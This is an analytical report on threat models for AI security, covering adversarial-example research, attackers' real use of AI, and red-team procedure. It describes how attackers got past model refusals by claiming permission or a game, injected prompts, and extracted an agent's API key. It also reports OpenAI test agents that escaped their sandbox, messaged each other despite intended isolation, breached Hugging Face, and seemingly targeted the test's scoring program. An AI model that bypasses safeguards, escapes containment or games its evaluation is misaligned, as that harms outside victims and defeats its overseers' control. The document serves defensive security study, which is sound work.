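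A jailbreak test can also include requests that a model could answer without breaking the policy. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks reported a success rate of over 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering seven arguably would, and answering the other two would not.

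The construction company can more easily tell whether an attack succeeded, because its mail log shows whether the price reached an outside address. But a tester who counted every email in which the assistant followed a hidden instruction, even if the price never got out, would report a higher success rate for the same attack, and the two rates wouldn't be comparable.

### What an attacker loses by guessing

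An attacker who can't see inside a model can train a substitute, alter an input until it fools the substitute, and hope it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that this often works, but most later experiments made the attack easy by training both models on the same data. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), Alecci, Conti and colleagues describe wanting to attack the commercial models of large technology companies and realising that they had no idea what data to train a substitute on.

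Their experiment varied what the attacker knew about the target in three respects: the source of its training data, its architecture (internal design), and the balance between the classes in the data. The attacker's substitute model either matches the target or doesn't on each, which gives eight scenarios. The researchers trained 72 image classifiers on three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, with photographs from either Bing or Google. They used each classifier in turn as the substitute, altered images to fool it, and tested those images on all the classifiers for the same task. Including tests of simple alterations such as blurring, they ran nearly 13,000 tests.

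Whether the substitute had the same architecture as the target mattered most. The attacks transferred fairly well when it did and almost failed when it didn't. Simple alterations, which need no substitute, beat the mathematical attacks in 24 to 30 per cent of comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the architectures differed. This gives some experimental support to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, at least when they can't find out which model they face.

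Alecci and colleagues admit that their tasks are toy-like, and each of their attackers relied on a single substitute. They also note that an attacker without inside knowledge can't tell which of the eight scenarios he is in. Someone forecasting his success would therefore have to average the eight results, weighted by how likely each scenario is.

### The file detector in Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) later studied the malware detection used in Gmail. Gmail checks attachments with scanners that each specialise in a type of file, such as PDF documents or Windows programs, and a neural network called Magika helps to identify the type. The researchers changed a few bytes of a file so that Magika would misidentify its type and Gmail would send malware to the wrong scanner. Google had published Magika, and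 Gmail was running the published version, so anyone with an internet connection had white-box access to it, which is usually a generous assumption.

The researchers used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised. An attacker with the model's weights could fool it 90 per cent of the time by changing ten bytes. The researchers then assumed that the attacker didn't have the weights but could train one substitute with the same architecture and a different random starting point. The success rate fell by 55 percentage points, to 35 per cent.

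Secrecy gave much less protection against an attacker with more computing power. By training more substitute models and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once, he could get close to the success rate of a direct attack. Google could make this harder by hiding which parts of each file the model read, but an attacker who trained enough substitutes with different guesses about those parts still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The effect of one assumption can therefore depend heavily on another. An experiment that varied only the attacker's knowledge and limited him to one substitute would have made secrecy look like a much better defence than it is.

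Nasr and colleagues eventually found a defence that used secrecy better. Before the model reads a file, the system partly scrambles the bytes with a secret key, and the model learns to classify scrambled files. An attacker can train substitute models with other keys, but learns little about the real model from them. A well-resourced attacker with 512 substitutes succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, even when changing 50 bytes. Google now uses the defence in Gmail. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the key and the private model could still succeed.

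Most of these figures count files that Magika misidentified, but delivering malware takes more than that. With Google's permission, the team did get a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account they controlled. But they had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, and had to remove its ".pdf" extension because Gmail would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner anyway. A victim would then have to open a file with no extension, which works on some operating systems. The team reports no success rate for the complete attack.

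The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of how hard an attack is. A person who opens a document doesn't see its bytes, so an attacker can change a thousand of them as long as the file still works. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the number mainly to compare defences.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

An attacker who knows a model exactly may still fail because its owner has since changed it. This matters for network intrusion detectors, which classify traffic as harmless or malicious and need frequent retraining as traffic changes. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), which first appeared in 2023 and has since been revised, measures how quickly such knowledge becomes less useful.

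The experiment used three detectors trained on a public dataset of network traffic and retrained daily on a mixture of old and new data. The attacker knew each model completely on the first day and used that knowledge to attack it immediately, one day later, and two days later. The table gives the detectors' accuracy under one of the three attacks tested, an attack that follows the gradient in many small steps.

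| Detector | Before the attack | Attacker's knowledge is current | One day old | Two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear model (support vector machine) | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

If a day's delay can undo most of an attack, a test that assumes current knowledge will badly overstate what a slower attacker can achieve. But retraining changed the target detector as well as making the attacker's knowledge out of date. A new attack on each retrained model would have separated the two effects, but the results don't include one. The linear model's complete recovery is also surprising, because retraining on similar traffic would normally leave such a simple model with similar weights, so the old attack should still have partly worked. Someone should repeat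 the experiment before relying on that figure.

The attacker also had the unrealistic ability to edit the numbers the detector calculates from the traffic, whereas an outsider can change only the traffic itself. elShehaby and Matrawy chose this deliberately, reasoning that if basic retraining hampers an attacker with every advantage, it should hamper weaker ones too. This is plausible for attackers who need to know the model, but not for those who don't. As they note, retraining probably does little against someone who adds random padding to his traffic, although that attack is unreliable and can make the traffic easier to detect.

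They also found generous assumptions in attacks that other researchers had presented as realistic. In one, the attacker trains a substitute model on traffic from machines he has infected, but he needs half of the target's training data to do it.

### The case for the strongest attacker

The best argument for continuing to test against attackers with full access comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). They re-examined nine defences against adversarial examples from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The papers claimed that their methods withstood an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partly.

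All seven defences worked mainly by disrupting the gradient that an attack on an image classifier normally follows. Some added a step too jagged to have a useful gradient. Some added randomness, so the gradient changed each time the attacker calculated it. Others put the image through so many computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Standard attacks failed, but the altered images that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found them by replacing the jagged step with a smooth approximation, averaging over the randomness, or restating the problem to avoid the long computation.

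The table shows four of the defences. The first includes adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs until it classifies them correctly.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' own attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding the pixels, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 33% | 0% |
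| Replacing the image with a similar, more typical one | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training, one of the two defences that survived, kept 47 per cent accuracy without the pixel recoding and less with it. Anyone who trusted the original figures would have added the recoding and made their model less safe.

Athalye and colleagues used better attack methods while keeping to the threat model in each paper, including its limits on the attacker's access and on changes to the images. A threat model can therefore grant full access and still lead to a weak test, because the testers may not know how to use that access. This is why Athalye and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works.

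In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) reversed the usual experiment by keeping the attacker white-box and testing about 2,200 configurations of the intrusion detector. A network with one hidden layer and 30 inputs did best. Even when the attacker could make large changes, attacks on it succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with over 50 per cent against deeper networks with adversarial training. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that a detector that resists such a powerful attacker will resist a realistic one even better.

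That follows only if the attack makes full use of the attacker's access. The paper attributes part of the simple network's strength to gradient masking, the same general effect that made seven of the ICLR defences look strong, and it tests only three standard attacks, all of which follow the gradient. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a false result. One is that larger changes to the input don't raise the success rate, but here they did, which is reassuring. Another is that an attack that ignores the gradient does better than one that follows it, which these three attacks couldn't reveal. The simple network may be as robust as it looks, but testing that requires an attack designed specifically for it.

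The argument for adaptive testing applies equally to language models. A developer who tries a new defence only against published jailbreaks learns how it performs against people who have never studied it. Results from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that adaptive testing matters, including Wang and colleagues' on long conversations and Chouldechova and colleagues' on repeating plain requests. Neither team designed a separate attack for each of a group of new defences, so their results don't establish how many would fail. The figure of seven out of nine comes from image classifiers at a single conference and shouldn't be applied to language models.

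### Assumptions for a bound and for a forecast

The experiments support different assumptions for a worst-case safety bound and for a forecast of what likely attackers will do.

| Assumption | For a safety bound | For a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Everything except secrets the defender can protect and replace, such as a key | What likely attackers can find out, and how old it will be when they use it |
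| Method | A new attack designed for this defence | Methods that likely attackers already use or could afford to develop |
| Attempts | Unlimited, unless the system enforces a limit that attackers can't get around | The number they would make before giving up or getting blocked |
| Success | One success on any target | The attacker's actual goal, averaged over the targets he is likely to choose |

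A test that makes the assumptions needed for a bound can still miss a better attack. This happened with the seven broken defences, whose designers had assumed a powerful attacker.

This distinction largely settles a disagreement about intrusion detectors. Athalye and colleagues say that any convincing threat model should let the attacker query the system, and they object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. elShehaby and Matrawy reply, in effect, that a detector sends its verdicts to the network's administrators and an outsider never sees them. Unlimited queries are a sensible assumption for testing whether a detector would survive a leak or a dishonest employee, but probably the wrong one for estimating how many intruders will get past it next year.

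The same assumption can suit both a bound and a forecast until the system changes. When Gmail ran the published version of Magika, any attacker could download the model, so assuming full knowledge of it was right for a bound and realistic for a forecast. After Google switched to a private model with a secret key, a forecast based on every attacker having the weights would have been out of date.

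## Records of real attackers

Forecasting attacks requires facts that can't be learned in a laboratory, such as which methods attackers choose and when they give up. Since late 2025, AI developers and security companies have published large collections of such facts, drawn from attackers' accounts and computers, the systems they broke into, and decoys. In these records, attackers mostly use AI to do familiar things faster. When they attack an AI system, they usually go through the ordinary software around the model.

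### Accounts that Anthropic banned

Anthropic bans customers who use its Claude models for cyberattacks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to analyse. They summarised each account holder's actions, extracted the techniques, and matched them to ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations.

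Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 people, 560 (67 per cent) used it to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to spread from one computer to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement). Four in five used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding together the person's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. They read this as a sign that AI helps attackers do more, and concede that better detection may have contributed. Suppose Anthropic catches and documents a share *c₁* of the riskier accounts and a share *c₂* of the others. Then

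observed ratio of riskier to other accounts = true ratio × (c₁ / c₂)

The observed ratio of riskier accounts to the rest rose from 33:67 to 56:44, a factor of about 2.6. Better detection could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become 2.6 times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the others. That is a large improvement for six months, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

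Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement was the best marker of a high risk score. This result is partly circular because, by their own account, such techniques carry the most weight in their scoring.

Anthropic can't see what the same people did with other companies' models, and the sample leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch. A request for malware also doesn't show that anyone used the malware.

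### Chat logs that attackers left exposed

Programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep a log of the user's prompts on the user's own computer. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some attackers exposed these logs online by mistake, and Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected them.

Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports that the attackers usually got past a model's refusals just by claiming to have permission, without elaborate encoding or trickery. Some said they were taking part in an ethical hacking competition, or started a new session halfway through a task. One attacker switched from a model that refused to an uncensored model, which did the job without objecting. Another model objected to a person running denial-of-service attacks, but only after it had helped to build the tools.

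Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reports the same behaviour among Gemini users. An attacker linked to China asked Gemini for weaknesses in a system he had already broken into, and Gemini declined. He then said he was playing a hacking game, got useful answers, and began many later requests the same way. An Iranian group claimed to be students finishing a university project.

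These findings support the critics who say that jailbreak researchers spend too much effort on optimised attacks and too little on what ordinary people type. But the sample over-represents careless attackers, since careful ones don't leave their logs in public. Attackers also have no reason to try anything harder while a simple lie works, so the logs can't show what they would do if developers blocked it. Some of the people in the logs were looking for flaws to report for a reward, and their claims of permission may have been true, which is why a model has trouble telling them from criminals.

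Skill still mattered. Novices produced working tools but couldn't develop them further, while experienced attackers built sophisticated ones. One French-speaking hacker, whom Talos judged to be a novice or intermediate programmer, used AI to turn public information about a known flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. Axios reports that it scanned 9,180 computers and took credentials and source code from 54 systems, a success rate of 0.6 per cent. That rate may be enough for a thief who can try another computer with almost no effort, though it would be too low for a jailbreak paper to be published.

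### A year of reports from Google

Google can observe attackers through Gemini, its incident response firm Mandiant, and its tracking of hacking groups. It published five reports on attackers' use of AI between November 2025 and November 2026. In most of them it also stated what it had not yet seen, and those statements were soon out of date.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. The May edition (2026) added a zero-day exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Help Net Security summarises the September edition in *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) and the November edition in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

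| Edition | New finding | Not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Frequent attempts by companies and researchers to copy Gemini's abilities | Direct attacks on leading AI models by the state-backed groups that Google tracks |
| May 2026 | A criminal group's zero-day exploit, probably developed with AI | A breakthrough in getting past the core security of leading models |
| September 2026 | AI agents that ran a mass theft of credentials, planned and finished in under six hours | Fully autonomous pipelines used against real targets |
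| November 2026 | AI agents that found flaws, wrote exploits and launched them with no human in the loop | Complex attacks that are autonomous from start to finish |

The last two rows are ten weeks apart. The distinction between them is also unclear, because agents in the September campaign already scanned for weaknesses and solved technical problems without anyone intervening.

The evidence for the November finding came from a server that its operator had left exposed. The server held data stolen from victims and a system of agents that compared popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. A person had still built the system and connected it to the models. John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, told Hindustan Times that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster.

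The May finding is weaker evidence of harm. Google believes it may have stopped the criminals before they used their exploit, and the exploit works only for someone who already has a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Attackers can remove much of that evidence by deleting the comments, so this method probably misses careful ones.

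Google's counts need similar caution. It recorded 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, but a count doesn't show how anyone found the flaws. AI has also made it easy to fake proofs of concept. After the official fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online. Security researchers had to check each one, and the number of published demonstrations that week would have been a very poor measure of the threat.

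### Break-ins at AI services

In August, Microsoft (2026) reported on three break-ins. One victim ran a LiteLLM gateway, which passes requests from a company's applications to its AI providers. Another ran RAGFlow, which finds documents for a model to read, and the third ran Kestra, which carries out automated workflows. Microsoft thinks the attackers probably got in through these services, which their owners had exposed to the internet.

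The attackers wanted credentials, especially API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a paid service. On the gateway, they took keys from the running program and then from its database. On RAGFlow, they planted code that copied each new key as someone entered it. They also installed cryptocurrency miners on the gateway and on Kestra, and removed rival miners' scheduled tasks from the gateway. Microsoft describes their objectives as strikingly similar across the three cases, though it found no mining on RAGFlow.

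Nobody in these cases tried to fool a model, so a red team that tested only the models behind the three services would have missed all of the break-ins. The Carnegie Mellon reviewers found the same fault in the research literature. But the way Microsoft collects evidence makes this result more likely. Its security software records the programs that run on a server and the files they change, and those records would show very little if an outsider got a secret out of a chatbot through an ordinary-looking reply. Three cases also can't show how common such break-ins are.

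Security companies also set up decoys, which are fake AI services, and watch who attacks them, so no victim has to notice the attack. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that decoys run by the security firm Wiz attracted exploits against LiteLLM, cryptocurrency mining, attempts to extract credentials, and blind prompt injection, in which the attacker can't see how the system responds. So strangers do try prompt injection on systems they know nothing about. Records from decoys have a different bias, because decoys attract people who scan the internet for anything open. The rival bidder, who wants one company's price, would never come across one.

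Stolen keys are valuable because AI is expensive to run. Mandiant handled several cases in 2026 in which criminals used a victim's paid access to AI models, and Help Net Security reports fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. Underground shops resell the access.

According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, an attacker found an exposed control page for an agent belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and prompted the agent to reveal its API key. He used the key for about three weeks, consuming credits that METR valued at about $600,000. This is the closest case to the rival bidder's plan, because the attacker obtained a secret by asking an AI agent for it. However, he could type to the agent directly, while the rival has to hide his instructions in an email.

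A company that reads these records would add to its email assistant's threat model an attacker who wants the assistant's API key and has never heard of the construction contract. This attacker would look for a flaw in the server long before writing a clever email.

### Five imagined attacks and their real versions

The table compares the demonstrations with the earliest hostile uses in Google's reports. Earlier cases may exist, particularly for model extraction.

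| Attack | Demonstrated | First well-sourced hostile use | How the real version differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 2016 | 2025 | Companies and researchers questioned Gemini in order to train models on its answers, not to calculate its parameters |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2023 | 2025 | Malware carried instructions for AI security tools, to avoid detection |
| Self-replicating prompts | 2024 | Not found | – |
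| Invented package names | 2025 | Not found | In the nearest case, attackers made AI assistants recommend real malicious packages |
| Malware that calls a model | August 2025 | June 2025 | It spied on Ukrainian targets and demanded no ransom |

In the last row, the real attack was discovered before the researchers' prototype. In June 2025, two months before ESET found the New York University (NYU) prototype, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, that the Russian state-backed group APT28 was using against Ukraine. The malware posed as an image generator. It used a language model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to write commands for gathering information about the computer and copying the user's documents, then ran whatever the model returned. The NYU group believed that nobody had yet found such a threat in real use, so as far as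 they knew, their threat model was still speculative.

PROMPTSTEAL was also much simpler than the prototype. The researchers' program identified valuable files and wrote a ransom note tailored to them, while PROMPTSTEAL sent fixed requests for commands that a competent programmer could have written. Google's report also listed PromptLock, correctly, as an experimental proof of concept.

Another case suggests that the AI part of such malware can be the least reliable. In August 2025, attackers published 19 malicious versions of packages belonging to Nx, a popular set of programming tools, and compromised thousands of programmers' computers. Safety's *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* found that the malware's prompts often failed, because they depended on whether the victim had Claude or Gemini installed and because the models' responses varied. The rest of the attack worked well enough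 without the prompts.

Model extraction changed more between research and real attacks. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues solved for a model's parameters with at most a few thousand queries. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified over 100,000 prompts in one campaign against Gemini, which tried to make the model reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. An attacker can use such answers to train another model, which is called distillation. Most practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey allowed fewer than 100,000 queries, but a large public service evidently does receive that many from one source. Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning, but it is the only source for that claim.

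The malware in the row on prompt injection, which Google calls FRUITSHELL, contains text meant to mislead AI systems that inspect suspicious programs. This is indirect prompt injection, but it targets a defender's tool, whereas Greshake and colleagues had imagined ordinary chatbot users as the victims. Google observed attackers using the malware, but that doesn't show that the text misled any of those systems.

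The nearest case to an attack using invented package names involves TeamPCP, a criminal group that compromised several widely used software projects in March 2026, including LiteLLM. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the group altered the descriptions of open-source packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious ones. With this method, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a model to make up a name, and a defence that only checks whether a recommended package exists would not stop this attack.

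"Not found" means more for some attacks than for others. Let *v* be the chance that the records would show an attack if criminals were using it. An empty record then changes the odds that they are using it as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − v)

A worm that spreads from one email assistant to the next would be hard to overlook, so *v* might be 0.9. Someone who began with even odds would then put the probability at about 9 per cent. For a bidder who steals one price and keeps quiet, *v* might be 0.02, and the probability would barely fall, from 50 per cent to 49.5. Both values are guesses, but the absence of reported worms is clearly stronger evidence than the absence of reported bid thefts.

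### Incidents and exercises in ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue labels each case study as an incident, in which someone attacked a real victim, or an exercise, in which researchers or a red team showed what an attacker could do. This label applies to a whole case, whereas "Feasible", "Demonstrated" and "Realized" apply to individual techniques. Readers who ignore the case label will count demonstrations as attacks, and Raff and colleagues' rereading of well-known cases shows how easily that happens.

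One incident is enough to make a technique "Realized", no matter how much the attacker earned. Neither label shows whether the AI part of an attack contributed anything, and in the Nx case it often didn't.

ATLAS techniques include ways of using AI as well as ways of attacking it. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group matched the activity it had seen to twelve ATLAS techniques. Only two, jailbreaks and the compromise of AI software packages, are attacks on an AI system. The others mostly concern getting access to AI models or using them against someone else. The list includes fraudulent account registration but not indirect prompt injection or altered images, although researchers have written far more about the latter two.

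### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, though no one had told them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had deliberately relaxed their safeguards. Biasini recounts that they escaped the closed test environment, combined several real software flaws, and compromised Hugging Face's live systems in pursuit of their objective.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, and then moved to contain them. Between 16 and 20 July, nobody had publicly identified the attacker, and an analyst relying on the public record would reasonably have guessed that human criminals were responsible.

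METR investigated the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers.

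Before this breach, most people had treated an AI system that attacks outsiders on its own as hypothetical. One clear example shows that it can happen, so this attacker no longer fits the definition of a speculative threat model. The breach also shows that testers can't assume agents will stay where they are put and work separately as intended.

One breach can't be turned into a probability without knowing how many similar tests ended without one. It is also weak evidence about ordinary products, because these agents had a hacking task and weak safeguards, and an email assistant normally has neither. METR's account of the attack's aim describes a failure to keep to the terms of a test, which is alarming but isn't evidence of a lasting wish to harm Hugging Face or anyone else.

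Biasini further concludes that the capabilities exist and criminals need only add malicious intent. This goes too far, because OpenAI also supplied models with relaxed safeguards and the computing power to run more than a thousand agents. Criminals can steal some of these resources, as Mandiant's cases show, but the same Talos study found that unskilled users got poor results from AI even when the models complied.

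The breach is hard to anticipate in a threat model because the usual reasoning about motives doesn't apply. A thief weighs the reward against the expense and the risk of prison. The agents' aim was tied to a test score, somebody else paid for the computing, and the threat of punishment could deter only the people in charge of them. Hugging Face would have had little reason to list agents from another company's test among its likely attackers.

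It also doesn't fit clearly under either ATLAS case label, "exercise" or "incident". OpenAI began an exercise on its own systems, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part and suffered a real break-in. For Hugging Face it was an incident, and that seems the better label, because an attack is an exercise only if the target has given permission.

### What a list of techniques leaves out

In Anthropic's study, Guru and colleagues could match all 13,873 of their observations to categories in the ATT&CK catalogue, but they couldn't use those categories to distinguish their most dangerous attacker from many mediocre ones.

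That attacker ran a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. He connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools and let it carry out much of the campaign, from choosing the next step to running the commands, with a person stepping in at a few key moments. Anthropic gave him the maximum risk score of 100. He used 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable counts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

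The number of techniques an attacker used was once a rough guide to skill, because each one took time to learn. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people in the sample used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The espionage campaign stood out because an AI agent linked the techniques together and decided what to do next. ATT&CK had no entry for that, and Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for it.

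Arguably, ATT&CK shouldn't be expected to record this. It catalogues what attackers do to a system, and has never covered how many people were in a gang or how fast they worked. MITRE has also added AI-enabled techniques since the study. But even a new entry would show only that an attacker used an agent, and the danger depends on how much the agent did alone and how quickly. In a threat model, those facts belong under the attacker's resources. A defender who copies a list of techniques from ATT&CK and leaves the resources blank could plan for a person making one attempt an hour when the attacker is a program making thousands.

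### Why records cannot ground a threat model alone

These records cover only attackers who were detected. Talos and Google learned much of what they know from people who left files on open servers, and Anthropic from people whose requests exposed them. If skill helps attackers stay hidden, the records will understate the average attacker's skill.

Comparing two companies' records could in principle show how much both have missed. Biologists count fish this way. If one company knows of *a* attackers, another knows of *b*, and *m* appear in both lists, then

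estimated total = a × b / m

Hypothetical lists of 800 and 500 attackers, with 40 on both, would give an estimate of 10,000 attackers, including 8,740 that both companies had missed. The method works only if being on one list doesn't change an attacker's chance of being on the other. People who use Claude may not use Gemini, which would shrink the overlap and inflate the estimate. The companies would also have to match individual attackers across the lists, and Anthropic publishes its data without identities.

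Each company's platform limits which attacks it can see. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 about tools that claim to create autonomous agents, and said it had not yet seen such capabilities used in real attacks. Anthropic had announced the espionage campaign run through Claude Code three months earlier. Both statements could be true of what each company had observed, but a defender who read only Google's would have called a documented attacker speculative. A company that watched only its own models would have missed PROMPTSTEAL, which used an open model through Hugging Face.

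Records can't include an attack that no one has used yet. In early September 2026, requiring a recorded case would have ruled out a threat model with a fully automated exploit pipeline, even though other evidence could have supported it. Google had already described agents that found weaknesses and fixed their own errors, and attackers had an obvious motive to connect the remaining steps, because needing fewer people would lower their costs.

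Records also lack details about the particular company being defended. The construction company can learn from them that attackers try prompt injection, that they steal API keys for resale, and that an agent has revealed a secret when somebody asked. But it has to find out for itself who is bidding against it, what its assistant can open, and whether replies can reach an outside address.

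## Exercises: turning a threat model into a faithful test

A test can differ a good deal from the threat model it is based on. Testers may run short of time, the host may forbid a method the attacker would use, or someone may hand over a password so the test can proceed. Adversary emulation has a fairly settled procedure for limiting such changes and recording any that remain.

### From intelligence to a written plan

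*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), an EU law in force since July 2025, is one of the most detailed public versions of the procedure. It sets out how large banks, insurers, trading venues and payment firms must carry out threat-led penetration testing, the EU's term for red-teaming based on threat intelligence. The law doesn't cover the construction company, but the company could follow the same steps on a smaller scale.

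In the testing phase, an outside provider first spends about four weeks, typically, researching who might attack the firm and what they would find, such as leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, and employees' posts. The provider's staff must work separately from the testers, even if one company employs both. This is sensible because testers who write their own intelligence may well conclude that the most likely attacker uses the tools they already prefer.

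The provider then writes a profile of each likely attacker, covering motive, probable targets and methods. Sinha and colleagues recommend basing profiles on the host's own system records as well as outside intelligence, and updating them often. The host's records show what attackers have already tried on its systems, which public reports can't.

Next the team chooses TTPs that suit the profile. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how Microsoft's AI red team does this. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It describes each attack under five headings:

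- the system under test
- the actor whom the testers play
- the TTPs
- the weakness that lets the attack work
- the impact

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with impact, the last element in the scheme, and working backwards. A team that starts with a clever jailbreak will look for somewhere to use it, whereas a team that starts with an impact, such as a competitor learning a bid price, has to consider every way the price could leak.

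The actor need not be hostile, since Microsoft also tests what happens to ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. The scheme has no heading for the actor's budget or constraints, so a team could fill in all five headings and still assume that a petty fraudster has six months and a research laboratory.

In one operation, the team anticipated automated telephone scams. The actor was a scammer with access to a leading language model. The testers got round the model's refusals with a prompt stating that no user would be harmed. They also gave it information on persuasion techniques and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The team listed financial loss and identity theft under "impact", but described no trial in which anybody fell for a call. The operation shows that a scammer could build such a system,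 but how much money he would make with it is still a forecast.

Finally, the testers write the plan. Under the EU rules, it must identify the attacker in each scenario, the attacker's motives and goals, the target systems, and the "flags", or objectives the testers try to reach. It also covers the expected route, the schedule, and the methods that the testers may and may not use. The firm and the public authority overseeing the test approve the plan before the attack begins. This follows another recommendation from Sinha and colleagues, to make the threat model as specific as possible and then stick to it.

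### Who owes what to whom

The rules of engagement settle what each side may expect of the other. Sinha and colleagues divide the duties as follows.

| Matter | Host | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and scope | Sets the scope, the attacker profiles and their priority, and specifies what evidence it wants back | Advises from experience, puts the host's goals first, and keeps to the rules and the chosen threat models |
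| Legal position | Gives reasonable protection to people who test in good faith | Acts in good faith and stays within the agreed bounds |
| Publication | Sets a disclosure policy and allows publication after a grace period | Reports weaknesses in line with the policy |
| Warning others | Decides who will coordinate disclosure, and keeps the red team informed | Coordinates it if responsible, and otherwise considers asking about progress |

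The last row is important for AI because many products share the same weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues mention a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting training data. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models that had it too.

In the table, the red team is responsible for keeping to the threat model, but nobody is assigned to check that it does. Under the EU rules, the authority assigns each engagement test managers who see weekly progress reports and can challenge the testers' proposals. A small company has no such supervisor, but it could ask an employee from outside the security department to compare the testers' actions with the plan.

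### Help, departures and the report

The red team attacks the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks. The defenders don't know about the test, because people who expect an attack watch more closely.

If the testers get stuck, the host can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network, so that they can go on to the later stages. This saves time but changes what the result means, because

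chance of the whole attack = chance of getting in × chance of finishing once inside

Suppose testers who are given a login reach their flag in eight attempts out of ten. If an outsider would gain that access only one time in twenty, the outsider's chance of completing the whole attack is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent. A report that gave the 80 per cent figure without mentioning the login would describe an employee's chance of success rather than an outsider's.

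The EU rules allow changes to the plan, but the head of the firm's control team and the test managers must approve them, and the final report must list every departure and every leg-up. It would also help to record whether each departure made the attacker stronger or weaker. If testers have more help than the attacker would get, a failed attack is still reassuring, but the attacker may be unable to repeat a successful one. If testers have less help, a successful attack is convincing, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the attacker would fail too.

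The testers have four weeks to write their report, which must cover their successes, the flags they missed and the methods that failed. Testers and defenders go through the attack again together within ten weeks of its end. The reports go to the firm and its supervisors, so outsiders can't use them to calculate how often imagined attacks work.

### Room for one fictive threat

Article 10 of the regulation requires the firm to select at least three scenarios, of which at most one may be "non-threat-led". That scenario may use a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat", but it must be highly useful for anticipating how threats to the firm are likely to develop.

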